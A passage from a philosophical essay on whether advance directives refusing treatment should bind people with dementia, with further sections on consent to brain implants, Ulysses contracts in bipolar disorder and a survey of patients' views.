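Even if Ruth can value, her values may have changed in the wrong way. Karin Jongsma, a Dutch bioethicist, argues that people with dementia do not choose what they forget, so the values they still express should not take priority over those they expressed before. She contrasts them with an athlete who can no longer run after an accident and decides to stop caring about running and build his life around other things. Ruth's disease removed her concern for independence and left her concern for her family, without her choosing between them.

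Jongsma and her colleagues also distinguish preferences, which rest on values that a person has developed over time, from wishes, which come and go. They think it unlikely that people with dementia can form new preferences in this sense, so they would probably treat Ruth's plea as a wish. But Ruth developed her devotion to her daughter over decades, and only its place among her other values has changed.

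Sergeant rejects the distinction between losing a value and choosing to give it up. He argues that people don't choose most of their values, and that others respect those values anyway because people affirm them as their own. In his example, Carl as a teenager looked after his grandmother until dementia left her unable to recognise him. Carl tells his doctor that he wants no life-extending care if he ever reaches that stage. A car crash then destroys his memories of her illness. When his doctor reminds him of his instruction, he no longer thinks that recognising his family should matter to his care at the end of his life. Carl did not choose to forget, but it seems clear that his doctor should follow his new view.

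In a second version there is no crash, but Carl develops Alzheimer's disease. He forgets his grandmother's illness and comes to enjoy listening to the birds and talking to other patients. He says things are simpler now and he has learned to enjoy the experiences he has left. Sergeant argues that if an unchosen loss of memory didn't undermine Carl's authority in the first version, it doesn't do so here.

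However, Jongsma could use a difference between the two versions. After the crash, Carl can consider his old instruction, understand why he gave it and reject it. With Alzheimer's disease, he may no longer be able to do any of that. Jongsma could therefore concede that people needn't choose their values, but say that they must be able to revise them. We respect the values a woman absorbed from her parents partly because, as an adult, she can ask whether her parents were right. On this view, Ruth's devotion to her daughter lacks authority because Ruth can no longer weigh it against anything else, which brings Jongsma close to Dworkin.

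Sergeant replies that autonomy comes in degrees. People can understand a decision more or less well, and can have more or less control over it, so he thinks we should respect what remains of a patient's autonomy even after she fails a formal test of capacity. This is a good argument for giving Ruth's plea some weight, but it is less clear that a partly autonomous plea should override a fully autonomous refusal. If autonomy gives a choice its authority, one might expect the more autonomous earlier choice to have more authority.

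Sergeant proposes reinterpreting substituted judgement. Relatives usually ask what the patient would have wanted before she lost capacity. Sergeant would have them ask what she would want now if she could think it through and express it, using what they learn from watching and talking to her. For patients who can no longer value anything, or whose values others can no longer interpret, he would allow a directive to guide the decision, but only if it agrees with the patient's present interests. So he would not let a directive bind doctors against the present interests of a patient with dementia at any stage of the disease. However, his argument about values supports this conclusion only for patients who still have values.

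### What may people decide for their later selves?

Even someone who accepts precedent autonomy might want to limit it. Um's *Vices in Autonomous Paternalism* asks how far, and under what conditions, a person may restrict the liberty or agency of her future incompetent self. Suppose Ruth had also instructed her carers never to let her watch television, which she despised, or hold hands with another resident, which she would have found humiliating. Few people would want a nursing home to follow these instructions, but each concerns the character of the life she wanted to have led, so the integrity view seems to support them as much as her refusal of antibiotics.

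One explanation is that a refusal of treatment extends a right Ruth always had, that nobody treat her body without her consent, whereas she never had a right to have other people restrain her. Doctors could then follow her refusal while ignoring her views on television. But this explanation relies heavily on the difference between leaving someone alone and interfering with her, even though leaving Ruth alone will kill her and interfering would only spoil her afternoon.

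The philosopher Christine Korsgaard's work suggests a different way to set limits. She argues that the practical need to act makes someone a single agent. A person has one body, and her conflicting impulses can't all move it, so she must settle on reasons that she can treat as her own. She is also one agent over time, because almost anything she does, from cooking a meal to raising a child, depends on what she will do later. On this account, a person unifies herself by making choices and carrying them out. Japa Pallikkathayil applies this view to people who lose the capacity to decide. She treats the self in such cases as disintegrating and argues for limits on a person's authority over her future incompetent state.

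On an account of this kind, a person's earlier choices have authority over her later conduct because she needs them to hold her life together as an agent, so they should have less authority once she can no longer act as one. Some instructions might still help to preserve what unity remains, such as a request that her daughter take her to the church she has always attended, but refusing antibiotics does nothing for Ruth's agency now. A defender of directives would reply that people also plan for a time when they won't be acting at all, as when they write wills, and that carrying out such a plan completes something the agent began.

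Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote the best-known textbook of medical ethics, hold that doctors should generally follow what a patient wanted when she was competent, but may put her present interests first in rare cases, including Margo's. Soofi doubts that the exception can stay rare, because many nursing-home residents with dementia enjoy their days much as Margo does. The exception might instead depend on how severely the directive conflicts with the patient's interests, but then doctors would need to know how severe the conflict must be. Soofi prefers to treat earlier wishes as information for those who now decide, not as instructions. That avoids the problem of exceptions, but it gives up Buchanan and Brock's point that the patient had already decided.

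### Ruth's antibiotics

Ruth's doctors would reach different decisions depending on what they thought her present choices needed in order to have authority:

| | What the present self must be able to do | Can Ruth do it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Direct her life by her own convictions | No | Follow the directive |
| Jongsma | Choose new values, not merely lose old ones | No | Follow the directive |
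| Jaworska | Value something | Yes | Treat her |
| Sergeant | Value something that others can interpret | Yes | Treat her |
| Shiffrin | Make choices about her own experience | Yes | Treat her |

Much of this disagreement is about timing. If Ruth had caught pneumonia two years earlier, when her memory was only slightly impaired, and had asked for treatment, Dworkin would probably have agreed that she was still in charge of her life and could overrule her directive. Suppose instead that she catches it two years from now, when she no longer recognises her daughter and shows no sign of valuing anything, though she still asks for her blanket and pushes away food she dislikes. She would fall below both Dworkin's threshold and Jaworska's. Jaworska still would not automatically let her die, because she has argued separately that a patient's interest in survival can outweigh serious interests of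 her earlier self. On Shiffrin's account, Ruth's present will would count until she could no longer make any choices, and by then it could not conflict with her directive.

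## Does a person's good depend on earlier values or present ones?

Dworkin thought that even if Margo's doctors set autonomy aside and cared only about her good, they should follow her directive and let her die. Antibiotics may seem obviously better for her, since she enjoys her life and pneumonia would end it. But if Dworkin was right, respect for her choice and concern for her welfare lead to the same decision, and nobody has to say which matters more.

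In his 1986 article, Dworkin had already distinguished two ways of judging a patient's good. We can ask what would make the rest of her life as pleasant as possible, or what would make her life as a whole better. Suppose a man with dementia wants care that would make him a serious burden to his family, and that people lead better lives when they don't burden others. The care would then improve his remaining years but make his life as a whole worse.

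### Two kinds of interest

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin introduced the terms that most writers on the subject now use. *Experiential interests* are interests in having good experiences, such as a good meal or a warm room, and avoiding bad ones. *Critical interests* are interests in one's life going well by one's own values, whether or not one feels it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who wants to preserve his beautiful wooden boat. He wants the boat to survive, not just to enjoy sailing it, and others can look after it when he is too ill to see it.

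People regard their critical interests as more than tastes. Franklin-Hall explains in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024) that a father who values his children's success thinks he would be making a mistake, and would be worse off, if he didn't care about it. Dworkin also held that nothing can make a person's life better in this critical sense unless she endorses it at some level, because value "cannot be poured into a life from the outside". A scholar who appreciates only achievement therefore gains little from a warm family life, even if he would have lived better had he valued his family more.

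Dworkin's argument about Margo's good then has five steps:

1. Her refusal expressed a critical interest in not ending her life with dementia.
2. Her present pleasures serve only experiential interests, because she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole.
3. She still has the critical interest, although she has forgotten it, because she is the same individual and never gave it up.
4. Critical interests matter more to a person's good than experiential ones.
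5. It is therefore better for her if her doctors let her die.

The third step assumes that something can be good for a person who never feels the benefit. Many philosophers accept this, as Nagel did in the case of the man who never learns he was betrayed. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (Hawkins 2014) describes a patient for whom it is harder to accept. Rupina signed a directive like Margo's, knowing that dementia often progresses slowly and that some patients are happy. She simply disliked the thought of her life ending with a demented phase. She is now in the middle stage of Alzheimer's, content most of the time, and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. The betrayed man doesn't know what is happening to him, but if Rupina's carers refuse to treat her pneumonia, she will know she is in danger and will hate it.

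Dworkin gives her distress some weight, but he thinks how her life ends matters more. He compares the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which can affect the whole work. This argument doesn't always favour an early death. He thinks that if a woman has fought hopeless odds all her life, it may be better for her to go on fighting death even when she is unconscious.

Jaworska rejects the second step for patients who can still value things. Ruth's devotion to her daughter and her earlier wish for independence are both critical interests, so ranking critical interests above experiential ones can't settle her case. Hawkins points out that Dworkin could still say the earlier interest matters more. She would instead challenge the assumption that values a patient no longer holds affect her good at all.

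### What can a decision still change?

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser challenged that assumption in 1986. She argued that a surrogate can affect a patient's present and future, but not the past. If the patient once wanted something she will now never have, that is unfortunate, but nobody can go back and give it to her. Dresser also thought that patients' interests depend on their present capacities. In a passage that Franklin-Hall quotes, she called it "nonsense" to claim that matters such as dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severely compromised minds.

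The Stanford entry gives two answers on Dworkin's behalf. One is that people can still meet some past interests. They can preserve the sailor's boat for his sake after he forgets it, and even after he dies, if interests survive death. The other is that the critical interests a person defined for herself while she was autonomous remain her most important ones for as long as she exists, even if she can no longer care about them, so they aren't really past.

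The boat example shows that an old interest can still be met, but not how much meeting it matters when it conflicts with a present one. A dead sailor loses nothing if the boat is kept. But suppose he is alive, has dementia and has forgotten the boat, and his family could sell it to pay for a room overlooking the harbour. Some people who would keep the boat for him after his death would sell it in this case. On Dworkin's second answer, keeping the boat is in the living man's interest too, but it may still matter less to his good than the room. To rule that out, Dworkin needs his claim that critical interests come first.

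### Do critical interests always come first?

In healthy people, values usually do outrank comfort. Violinists practise until their fingers hurt, parents lose years of sleep for their children, and most of them think their lives are better for it. But a violinist still values the music while she feels the pain, and judges for herself that it is worth it. Rupina has lost the conviction that once made an early death seem worthwhile, so she would feel the fear of dying without it. Examples like the violinist's show that values can outrank comfort while a person still holds them, which doesn't establish that Rupina's earlier values outrank her comfort now.

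A strict ranking also has implausible results. Franklin-Hall denies that the smallest gain in someone's critical interests matters more than sparing her intense and prolonged pain. Suppose a woman who admired the Stoics asked never to have morphine because she wanted to face pain with a clear head. She now has dementia and a broken hip, and she is screaming without knowing why it hurts. Withholding morphine would fulfil her earlier ideal, but it is hard to believe it would be good for her.

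Someone who rejects the strict ranking can still let earlier values decide some cases. A permanently unconscious patient has no experiences to lose, and in other cases the patient gives up very little. If a lifelong vegetarian with dementia reaches for a ham sandwich but would be just as happy with cheese, her carers can give her cheese. But following Margo's directive would take away every pleasure she has left. Her critical interests might outweigh those pleasures, but a defender of the directive would have to compare the two to show this, because he could no longer appeal to a general rule.

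### Can something be good for you if it leaves you cold?

Hawkins thinks no such comparison is necessary, because Rupina's earlier values don't count towards her present good. They may be useful evidence of it, since someone who always loved classical music will probably still enjoy it. But if she no longer enjoys it, playing it to her does her no good.

One reason for counting the earlier values is that Rupina formed them as an autonomous adult. Hawkins replies that people often achieve what they have carefully chosen and find no value in it. She cites the philosopher Peter Railton's example of Beth, a happy accountant who wants most of all to be a writer, tries it, and learns that she isn't cut out for it. An autonomous wish may be good evidence of what will benefit someone, but the person can still be wrong, as Beth was.

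Hawkins rejects another possible reason, which is that the earlier Rupina has interests of her own that compete with those of the present Rupina. Hawkins imagines Fariya, a poet who becomes an ambitious literary critic in a profession that looks down on critics who write poetry. A friend who arranged to publish her old poems would harm her, and according to Hawkins, we can see this without weighing the young poet's wishes. Treating the earlier Rupina like someone who has died wouldn't help either. If a charity worker could give the same benefit to a living stranger or a dead one, Hawkins thinks it would be preposterous to regard their claims as equal.

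Dworkin's reason was that a life can have value as a whole, so its earlier parts help determine what would be a good ending. Hawkins replies with a principle she calls *non-alienness*, on which something is good in itself for a person at a given time only if that person responds positively to it then, or would if aware of it. The response may be a feeling or a judgement.

On this principle, unpleasant things can be worth doing. A child who hates broccoli may still benefit from eating it, because it keeps her healthy enough to play football. A man who thinks dancing is stupid may do well to take lessons if he will come to love it, though on Hawkins's view dancing isn't good for him until he does. But an early death isn't good in itself for Rupina, because she will never welcome it, and it won't lead to anything she would welcome.

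Dworkin's supporters could answer that a fitting end is good for a person without being good for her at any particular time. Hawkins finds such timeless goods very odd, because the things that benefit people happen at particular times in their lives. This is perhaps her weakest reply, since someone who believes that a life can have a good shape would expect that good to belong to the life as a whole rather than to any one moment.

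Hawkins is writing only about Rupina's good. She takes no position on whether respect for autonomy requires doctors to follow the directive anyway. She also stresses that many people with Alzheimer's are frightened or anxious much of the time, and living longer may not be good for those people.

### Values that the disease took away

Franklin-Hall tests Hawkins's principle with the story of Jay, an alcoholic who abandoned his family. Twenty-five years later, he writes his daughter Kate a long apology. Above all, he wants her to forgive him in her heart. In one version, she does, but he dies before he hears of it. Hawkins can say that this was good for him, because he would have been pleased if he had known. In the other version, Kate leaves a message forgiving him. Jay hears and understands it, but he is so ill that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. Hawkins's principle implies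 that Kate's forgiveness did him no good in this case.

Franklin-Hall thinks it did, because Jay's annoyance came from feeling wretched and did not reflect what he really thought. Franklin-Hall concludes that a person's good depends on her authentic perspective, not on how she reacts in whatever state she is in. Hawkins might concede this about Jay but deny that it applies to Rupina, because her contentment isn't a passing mood and she will never again have a different outlook.

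Franklin-Hall replies that a patient's authentic perspective can include values she no longer holds. Healthy people are *answerable* for giving up a value, meaning that it makes sense to ask them why they did. Even someone who let an old ideal fade without thinking can usually understand what he once saw in it, but a patient with dementia may not be able to. As the philosopher Dennis McKerlie puts it, she "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". Franklin-Hall argues that if she can't understand why she held a value, she hasn't revised it, so it remains her last verdict. He calls it an *enduring interest*.

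Franklin-Hall gives the example of Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and has been giving away family heirlooms to neighbours and friends with evident joy. Keeping them in the family used to mean a great deal to her. In later work, Jaworska holds that a patient's present outlook has sole authority over her interests as long as she can care about things, and that her former values count only after that. Franklin-Hall points out an odd consequence of this view. At eighty-five, Ms Bell still cares about making people happy, so keeping the heirlooms in the family has no bearing on her good. If she no longer cares about anything by eighty-eight, keeping them becomes important to her good again.

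Franklin-Hall avoids this by asking about each value separately. Ms Bell can have both an enduring interest in keeping the heirlooms and a present interest in the pleasure of giving. Her daughter might put the most important pieces away and leave her plenty of other things to give. But former values don't always endure. He would discount those that depended on a false prediction about life with dementia, and those that were only ever about enjoyment.

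When an enduring interest conflicts with a present one, he suggests imagining the patient as she was just before her dementia began. She observes her present self with sympathy, knows that she is about to take that self's place, and tells us what she wants. This differs from the *Quinlan* court's lucid interval because she must consider her present self's concerns as well as her old values. If Margo had expected to be miserable, she might withdraw her refusal when she saw how cheerful she is. Rupina already knew that she might be happy, so she would probably refuse again unless the thought of being so afraid of dying moved her.

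Franklin-Hall concedes that his test may give some priority to the earlier perspective, but he sees no alternative, because only the unimpaired person can consider both perspectives. He doesn't offer the test as a way to settle life-and-death decisions, which he thinks may raise other moral issues. His account keeps part of Dworkin's view, since a patient's forgotten values can still affect her good, but they no longer automatically override her present ones.

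### Does dementia spoil the life before it?

Some defenders of directives think dementia damages even the years before it began. Norman Cantor writes that it would "soil" the personality he has deliberately cultivated. The philosopher Jeff McMahan calls a period of dementia "an excrescence dangling at the end" of a life and believes it can reduce the value of what came before.

Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, argues that dementia can't reduce the value of the life that came before it. (*Eudaimonia* is the ancient Greek term for flourishing over a lifetime.) If a person discovers that her partner has led a secret double life throughout their relationship, the discovery does reduce the value of the years they shared, because those years were never what she took them to be. Dementia exposes no such falsehood, so a woman who taught well for forty years still did so even if she develops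 dementia at eighty.

This seems right about the earlier years, but Dworkin doesn't need to deny it. Byers also notes that Dworkin never put the point as strongly as Cantor and McMahan did. A weak final chapter doesn't make a novel's earlier chapters any less good, but the novel would have been better with a stronger one. Similarly, dementia could make someone's life less good as a whole without making her years of teaching any less good.

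Byers takes a second argument from the philosopher David Velleman. He accepts that the shape of a life matters. Most people would rather overcome hardship early and succeed late than the reverse, even if the second life contained more good moments. But he calls what is good for someone at a particular moment "an autonomous mode of value", and denies that the good of a whole life automatically takes priority over it. If he is right, Margo's pleasant afternoons are worth having even if they add nothing to the story of her life. Byers objects to assuming from the start that a patient's present well-being is worth very little, though she doesn't claim that it must always prevail.

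### Interests that weaken with distance

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan gives a different reason for discounting the later years. He describes a woman who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work and is in the very early stages of Alzheimer's. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* reproduces the case, in which she believes living on with dementia would be "horribly degrading, worse than simply ceasing to exist". She signs a directive refusing life-saving treatment. Later she forgets the directive, catches pneumonia and wants to live.

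McMahan thinks that being the same individual as a later patient gives you only a minimal reason to be concerned about her for your own sake. Any further reason depends on how closely your mind is connected to hers, which depends on how much of the brain's organisation persists. A *time-relative interest* is an interest weighted by this connection. His view conflicts with the common assumption that prudence requires equal concern for every part of one's future.

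Suppose another contented year with dementia is worth 10 units to the person living it. When the woman signs her directive, her connection to that later patient is only 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the year counts as 10 × 0.2 = 2 for her. Suppose also that having less dementia at the end of her life is worth 6 to her at that time. She then has good reason to refuse treatment. But the weights change by the time she has pneumonia, if we assume that she is fairly closely connected to her own next year:

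| | When she signs | When she has pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Another contented year, worth 10 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 |
| Less dementia at the end of her life, worth 6 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 |

Time-relative interests alone therefore favour antibiotics for the patient who is now ill, as Hawkins notes. McMahan still sides with the earlier self. According to the Stanford entry, he regards her as the rational and autonomous "higher self", whose interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. He also thinks a patient with severe dementia has no strong interest in continuing to live, which in the example would mean replacing the 0.8 with a much lower number. If the patient forgets each day by the next, her connection to herself a year from now might also be 0.2, and the year would count as only 2 for her too.

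The same discount also weakens the earlier self's objection. If she dreaded the indignity of the demented years themselves, she must discount it, because it would happen to someone with whom she has little connection. An indignity that is bad to degree 10 for the later patient counts as only 2 for her. Her objection keeps its full weight only if dementia is bad for her life as a whole. Hawkins builds an argument of this kind from McMahan's writing, though she isn't sure he would accept it. On this argument, dying isn't good for the patient now, but it is still the best choice because it completes her life better. If McMahan accepted it, he would have to answer the same objections as Dworkin.

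The philosopher David DeGrazia tries to connect the two selves through the stories people tell about their lives. In *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005), he suggests that if the earlier self sees the years of dementia as a true stage of her story, she has reason to care strongly about them, even though her mind has little connection to them. In the example, her connection of 0.2 might rise to 0.7, and the contented year would count as 7 when she signs.

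Jaworska objects that this makes rational concern for oneself partly a matter of choice. People can choose their projects and their friends, but a smoker of thirty can't make his health at seventy unimportant by leaving old age out of his story. And a man with the delusion that a stranger's life is part of his own doesn't gain a self-interested reason to fear the stranger's toothache. The proposal also seems to suit the wrong patients. People who sign directives like the creative woman's often do so because they regard life with dementia as no part of who they are, so their stories would do nothing to strengthen their connection to the later patient.

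*Ethics of care challenge to advance directives for dementia patients* also appeals to life stories, but treats the present patient as the author. On this account, the creative woman can still add to her own story, and her doctors respect her by caring about her present wish to live, even if she did not form it competently. This is easier to accept while she can remember enough to connect one day with the next. Without that memory, she may still want to live, but it is less clear that she is adding to her story.

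### How vital is each interest?

Jaworska agrees with McMahan that a strong interest of the earlier self can outweigh a trivial interest of the present one. But in unpublished work that she summarises in the Stanford entry, she proposes comparing how vital each interest is before deciding which should prevail. The proposal concerns patients whose dementia is so severe that they no longer have the capacities of a person. She thinks a patient who still has those capacities also has a right to have her present interests control her treatment.

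Suppose a woman refused treatment only because she didn't want to complicate her relations with relatives she didn't care about much. Her wish to die is weak. If she now enjoys her days, she has a substantial interest in continuing to live, and Jaworska would have her doctors treat her. Anyone who believes that critical interests always come first would have to disagree, if the woman's reason expressed a critical interest at all.

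The creative woman's wish was much stronger. Jaworska accepts that the woman had a serious interest in the integrity of her life story, but argues that a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well. The woman's present interest in surviving is more vital, since everything she still has depends on it. It is also an *active* interest, meaning that she has it now and has reason to care strongly about it. So Jaworska concludes that doctors should treat her too.

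The woman herself would have rejected this estimate of the damage, because she thought dementia worse than ceasing to exist. If Jaworska measured each interest by how much its holder cared about it, the refusal might well take priority. Jaworska therefore needs a reason to think that the woman overestimated the damage. Someone could have tested this by asking the woman, before her decline, whether she would accept two years of dementia in return for the time to finish her last book. If she would, then other things in her life mattered more to her than avoiding dementia, even though avoiding it was very important to her. That would support Jaworska's view that the damage has a limit, though it would not show that the limit is lower than the value of the patient's survival.

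The comparison can also favour the earlier self. Franklin-Hall describes Mr Amato, who wanders half undressed around the common areas of his nursing home and doesn't mind, although privacy used to be part of his idea of dignity. If he hardly notices when someone helps him with his shirt, his earlier interest in privacy should probably prevail. Giving it priority is harder to defend if he is terrified every time a carer tries to dress him.

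A patient's interest in survival may also become less important as her dementia advances. The antibiotics now offer Margo many more days of painting and music. If she later becomes unable to recognise her song or take pleasure in anything else, they will offer her much less, and even a fairly weak earlier wish to die could then outweigh her interest in survival.

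## When can a person make a choice that they cannot later cancel?

People who have the mental capacity to decide can take back almost any decision about their own bodies. The later choice takes priority even if the earlier one was calmer, kinder and better informed. For example, a woman might sign a consent form to give her brother a kidney, then tell the surgeon on the morning of the operation that she can't go through with it. Her consent from a month earlier does not permit the surgeon to sedate her and take the kidney.

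Fear may have made the woman's second choice worse than her first, so the second can't prevail on the grounds that it is wiser. Thomas Hobbes suggested a better reason in *Leviathan* (1651): "he that can bind, can release". Someone who owes an obligation only to herself can release herself whenever she likes. If the woman sells her car, the buyer gains a right to it and can hold her to the sale. Her brother may have her promise, and she may owe him a painful apology, but she never gave him her right to decide what happens to her kidney. She still has that right on the morning of the operation and uses it again when she refuses.

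Under section 25 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, an advance refusal of treatment doesn't apply while the patient has the capacity to accept or refuse it herself.

### Refusing to give up an implant

A less familiar example comes from medical trials of brain-computer interfaces, which convert brain activity into commands so that a paralysed person can move a cursor or a robotic arm. Before having electrodes implanted, some participants sign a form stating that surgeons will remove the device when the study ends. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) ask what should happen if a participant later refuses to have it removed.

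By that time she may no longer regard the device as equipment. One user said that after a couple of days' training she began to call the robotic arm her arm. Another, Patient R, had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. She had not wanted it removed, and she described its removal as the loss of "a part of me".

Zhao and Lin distinguish between whether a woman's consent to an implant was valid when she signed and whether it still has authority once the device has become part of how she acts. She may have understood everything the researchers could tell her and still not have known what living with the implant would be like. Zhao and Lin argue that advance directives don't normally bind a competent person who has changed her mind, so comparing the consent form to a directive doesn't show that it binds her later self. They think the change in her wishes is no reason to consider her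 less autonomous than when she signed, though they don't claim she is more so.

This answer seems right, but it makes their argument about the device becoming part of her less important than they suggest. The kidney donor can refuse out of fear alone, so a participant who thinks of her implant as a gadget can surely refuse because she dreads another operation.

Her attachment to the device matters more when she wants others to do more than leave her alone. An implant needs batteries, software updates and repairs, and her right to refuse surgery doesn't entitle her to years of maintenance. Zhao and Lin propose that participants should keep an integrated device by default where this is safe and someone can support it, and that leaving a study should not automatically mean losing the implant. They give a competent participant's preference "substantial weight", but think removal may be required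 if keeping the device is too dangerous. In Groll's terms, her will carries weight but doesn't settle the matter, so it has less authority than the kidney donor's.

### Ulysses and the blanket

Sometimes people want to lose the power to change their minds. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He does beg when he hears the song, but the crew keep him tied.

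The social theorist Jon Elster took the story as his model in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his definition, a person binds himself when he carries out one decision to make it more likely that he will carry out another later. The first decision must set something in motion in the outside world, so resolving to get up early doesn't count, but putting the alarm clock across the room does.

Most self-binding of this kind raises no question of authority, because nobody has to overrule the person's later wishes. A man who puts his alarm clock across the room still chooses to get out of bed and silence it. The economist Thomas Schelling described a clinic in Denver where patients addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their addiction, which the clinic would mail if a random test found the drug. One doctor addressed his letter to the board that licensed him. He could still take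 cocaine, but he would risk losing his license.

Ulysses needed men who would disobey a direct order from him. Whether they should have disobeyed depends on what was wrong with the order. Schelling recalled that as a boy he wanted to toughen himself for polar exploration, so he resolved at bedtime, when he was warm, to sleep with one blanket too few. He woke in the night too cold to fetch the blanket and swore to put it back the next day, but by the next evening he was warm again and made the same decision. If he had asked his mother to hide the blankets and ignore his complaints, she would have had no obvious reason to prefer the opinion he held when warm to the one he held when cold. He understood the plan in both states, and only his view of whether it was worth the discomfort changed. Ulysses at the mast, by contrast, could think only about reaching the Sirens, and he would have died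 if his crew had obeyed him.

### When self-binding is defensible

A psychiatric patient can write a *self-binding directive*, also called a Ulysses contract, which instructs doctors to override her refusal of treatment during a future episode of illness. According to Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the directive is unusual because the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. Bipolar disorder suits this arrangement best because a person may lose the capacity to decide about treatment during a severe episode of mania or depression, but she usually regains it afterwards.

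The patient should write the directive to cover a loss of capacity that she can foresee. If doctors used it to override her refusal while she could still decide for herself, they would be doing something a surgeon may not do to a kidney donor who withdraws consent. Some writers have still proposed directives that would apply whether or not she had lost capacity, because early treatment works better and the first signs of mania often appear before capacity is lost.

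She also needs to describe a clear trigger, such as three nights without sleep together with large purchases on credit. If she writes only that doctors should step in when she is "unwell", they will have to decide what that means, and the authority for treating her will come more from their judgement than from hers.

Finally, there should be good reason to expect recovery, and a limit on how long the treatment can last. The directive then only suspends her power to revoke it. If she hated the treatment, she can cancel or rewrite the directive when she is well.

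Dutch law includes versions of these safeguards. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* explains that an independent physician must assess the patient's capacity, and the patient must specify the circumstances for compulsory treatment, the treatment itself, its maximum duration and the conditions for stopping it. But legal authorisation to act on the directive can take more than four weeks, and by then a manic patient may already have spent her savings. An interview study also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few people have completed these directives, although the Netherlands has had rules for them since 2008.

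### Thanks afterwards

Doctors who treat a patient against her wishes often say that she will thank them later. Davis's idea of subsequent consent is a philosophical version of this claim. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) cites a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later considered their involuntary treatment justified. One respondent to the paper's own survey reported often coming out of an episode "extraordinarily grateful" not to have died by suicide.

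But the treatment itself may have produced the gratitude, as the sect leader's school would have produced the reluctant daughter's. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has shown that approval can mislead even without manipulation. A girl who has a baby at fifteen may later love the child so much that she can't wish she had waited. She would still have been right to wait, since she would then have loved a different child and been glad about that. If a person would approve of either outcome, her approval can't show which was better.

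Asking patients in the clinic also leaves out those who broke off contact with their doctors, and those who stayed may hesitate to criticise people whose help they still need.

These objections are weaker when the patient signed a self-binding directive. She asked for the treatment before the episode, so the treatment can't have created her approval, and it returns her to values she already held. Her later thanks mainly confirm that the doctors understood her. If she is furious instead, her anger doesn't show that they wronged her, because they did as she asked. It does give her a strong reason to change the directive.

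The same test gives a different result for the brain implant, because the participant began wanting to keep it only after she had used it. If doctors offered her attachment as proof that they had been right to implant it without her consent, the objection about manufactured approval would be strong. But she is refusing an operation now, not justifying anything that someone did to her, and people can refuse operations for reasons that their treatment gave them.

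### What people with bipolar disorder think

Gergel and colleagues studied what potential users thought of self-binding directives. In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Over six weeks 1,131 people completed it or a parallel version for carers, a response rate of 5.6 per cent. The researchers analysed the answers of 932 people who said that a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder.

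The questionnaire described a "self-binding statement" as one in which a person wants others to respect her care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode. Asked whether this was a good idea, 719 people (77 per cent) answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes". Another 120 (13 per cent) were neutral, and 90 (10 per cent) answered "probably no" or "definitely no". An open question then asked why. After excluding unclear answers, the researchers had 565 explanations, from 463 supporters, 37 neutral respondents and 65 opponents. They sorted the reasons into themes, and one answer could include several:

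| | Supporters | Neutral | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking can be valid during illness | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as safety | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Threat to rights or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Problems in writing or using the directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Supporters rarely relied on safety alone. Most said that during an episode they couldn't judge properly or weren't themselves. One already gave staff permission to detain her when necessary, and said this "gives back the power to me". Many opponents agreed that illness changed their thinking but denied that this made their thinking worthless. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote, claiming a right to make bad decisions. Another enjoyed being manic, got useful things done in that state, and thought her depressions did far more damage. She could,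 without contradiction, want a directive that covered her depression but not her mania, though she doubted any psychiatrist would agree to it.

Many respondents had relevant experience. Of those who gave reasons, 62 per cent had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 per cent had been formally detained. But the respondents were a small, self-selected group, mostly white British women. Neutral respondents were also much less likely to explain their answers, so the 77 per cent support in the full sample is a better figure to quote than the 82 per cent among those who gave reasons.

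The question's wording is also a problem because it never mentioned force. A care plan might ask for compulsory treatment, but it might also refuse hospital. One opponent was clearly thinking of a refusal, and objected that a person who had asked to stay at home might be dangerous and need hospital care. Support for sticking to a plan therefore isn't quite the same as support for forced treatment, although many of the written answers did discuss force.

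Most people presumably also filled in the survey while they were well, so it isn't surprising that they trusted their judgment when well more than their judgment when ill. Their answers still carry weight because they had experienced both states and could remember both. Gergel and colleagues add that respondents generally described losing capacity as a definite shift, which to some extent answers the fear that doctors will use a directive too early. But a patient may recognise the shift clearly in retrospect even if a doctor could not have recognised it at the time.

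### Dementia has no afterwards

A person writing a directive about dementia has never had the condition and will not recover from it, so she can't revise the directive after a first episode, or look back and thank her doctors or complain. Ulysses's crew kept him tied up for the sake of the man they would untie after passing the island, but no later Margo will benefit if her doctors withhold antibiotics.

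Wijsbek and his co-author Thomas Nys draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Like Franklin-Hall, they think a patient can keep values that she has lost the ability to reconsider. They quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who contrasts dementia with Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus. Saul gave up his values when he became Paul, whereas a patient with dementia has only lost sight of hers.

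This may show that the patient has not cancelled her directive. But the crew's case for ignoring Ulysses depended on protecting his future as well as on his inability to cancel his order. Doctors who follow a directive against a contented patient need another reason in place of protecting the patient's future.

### Mrs Cornel

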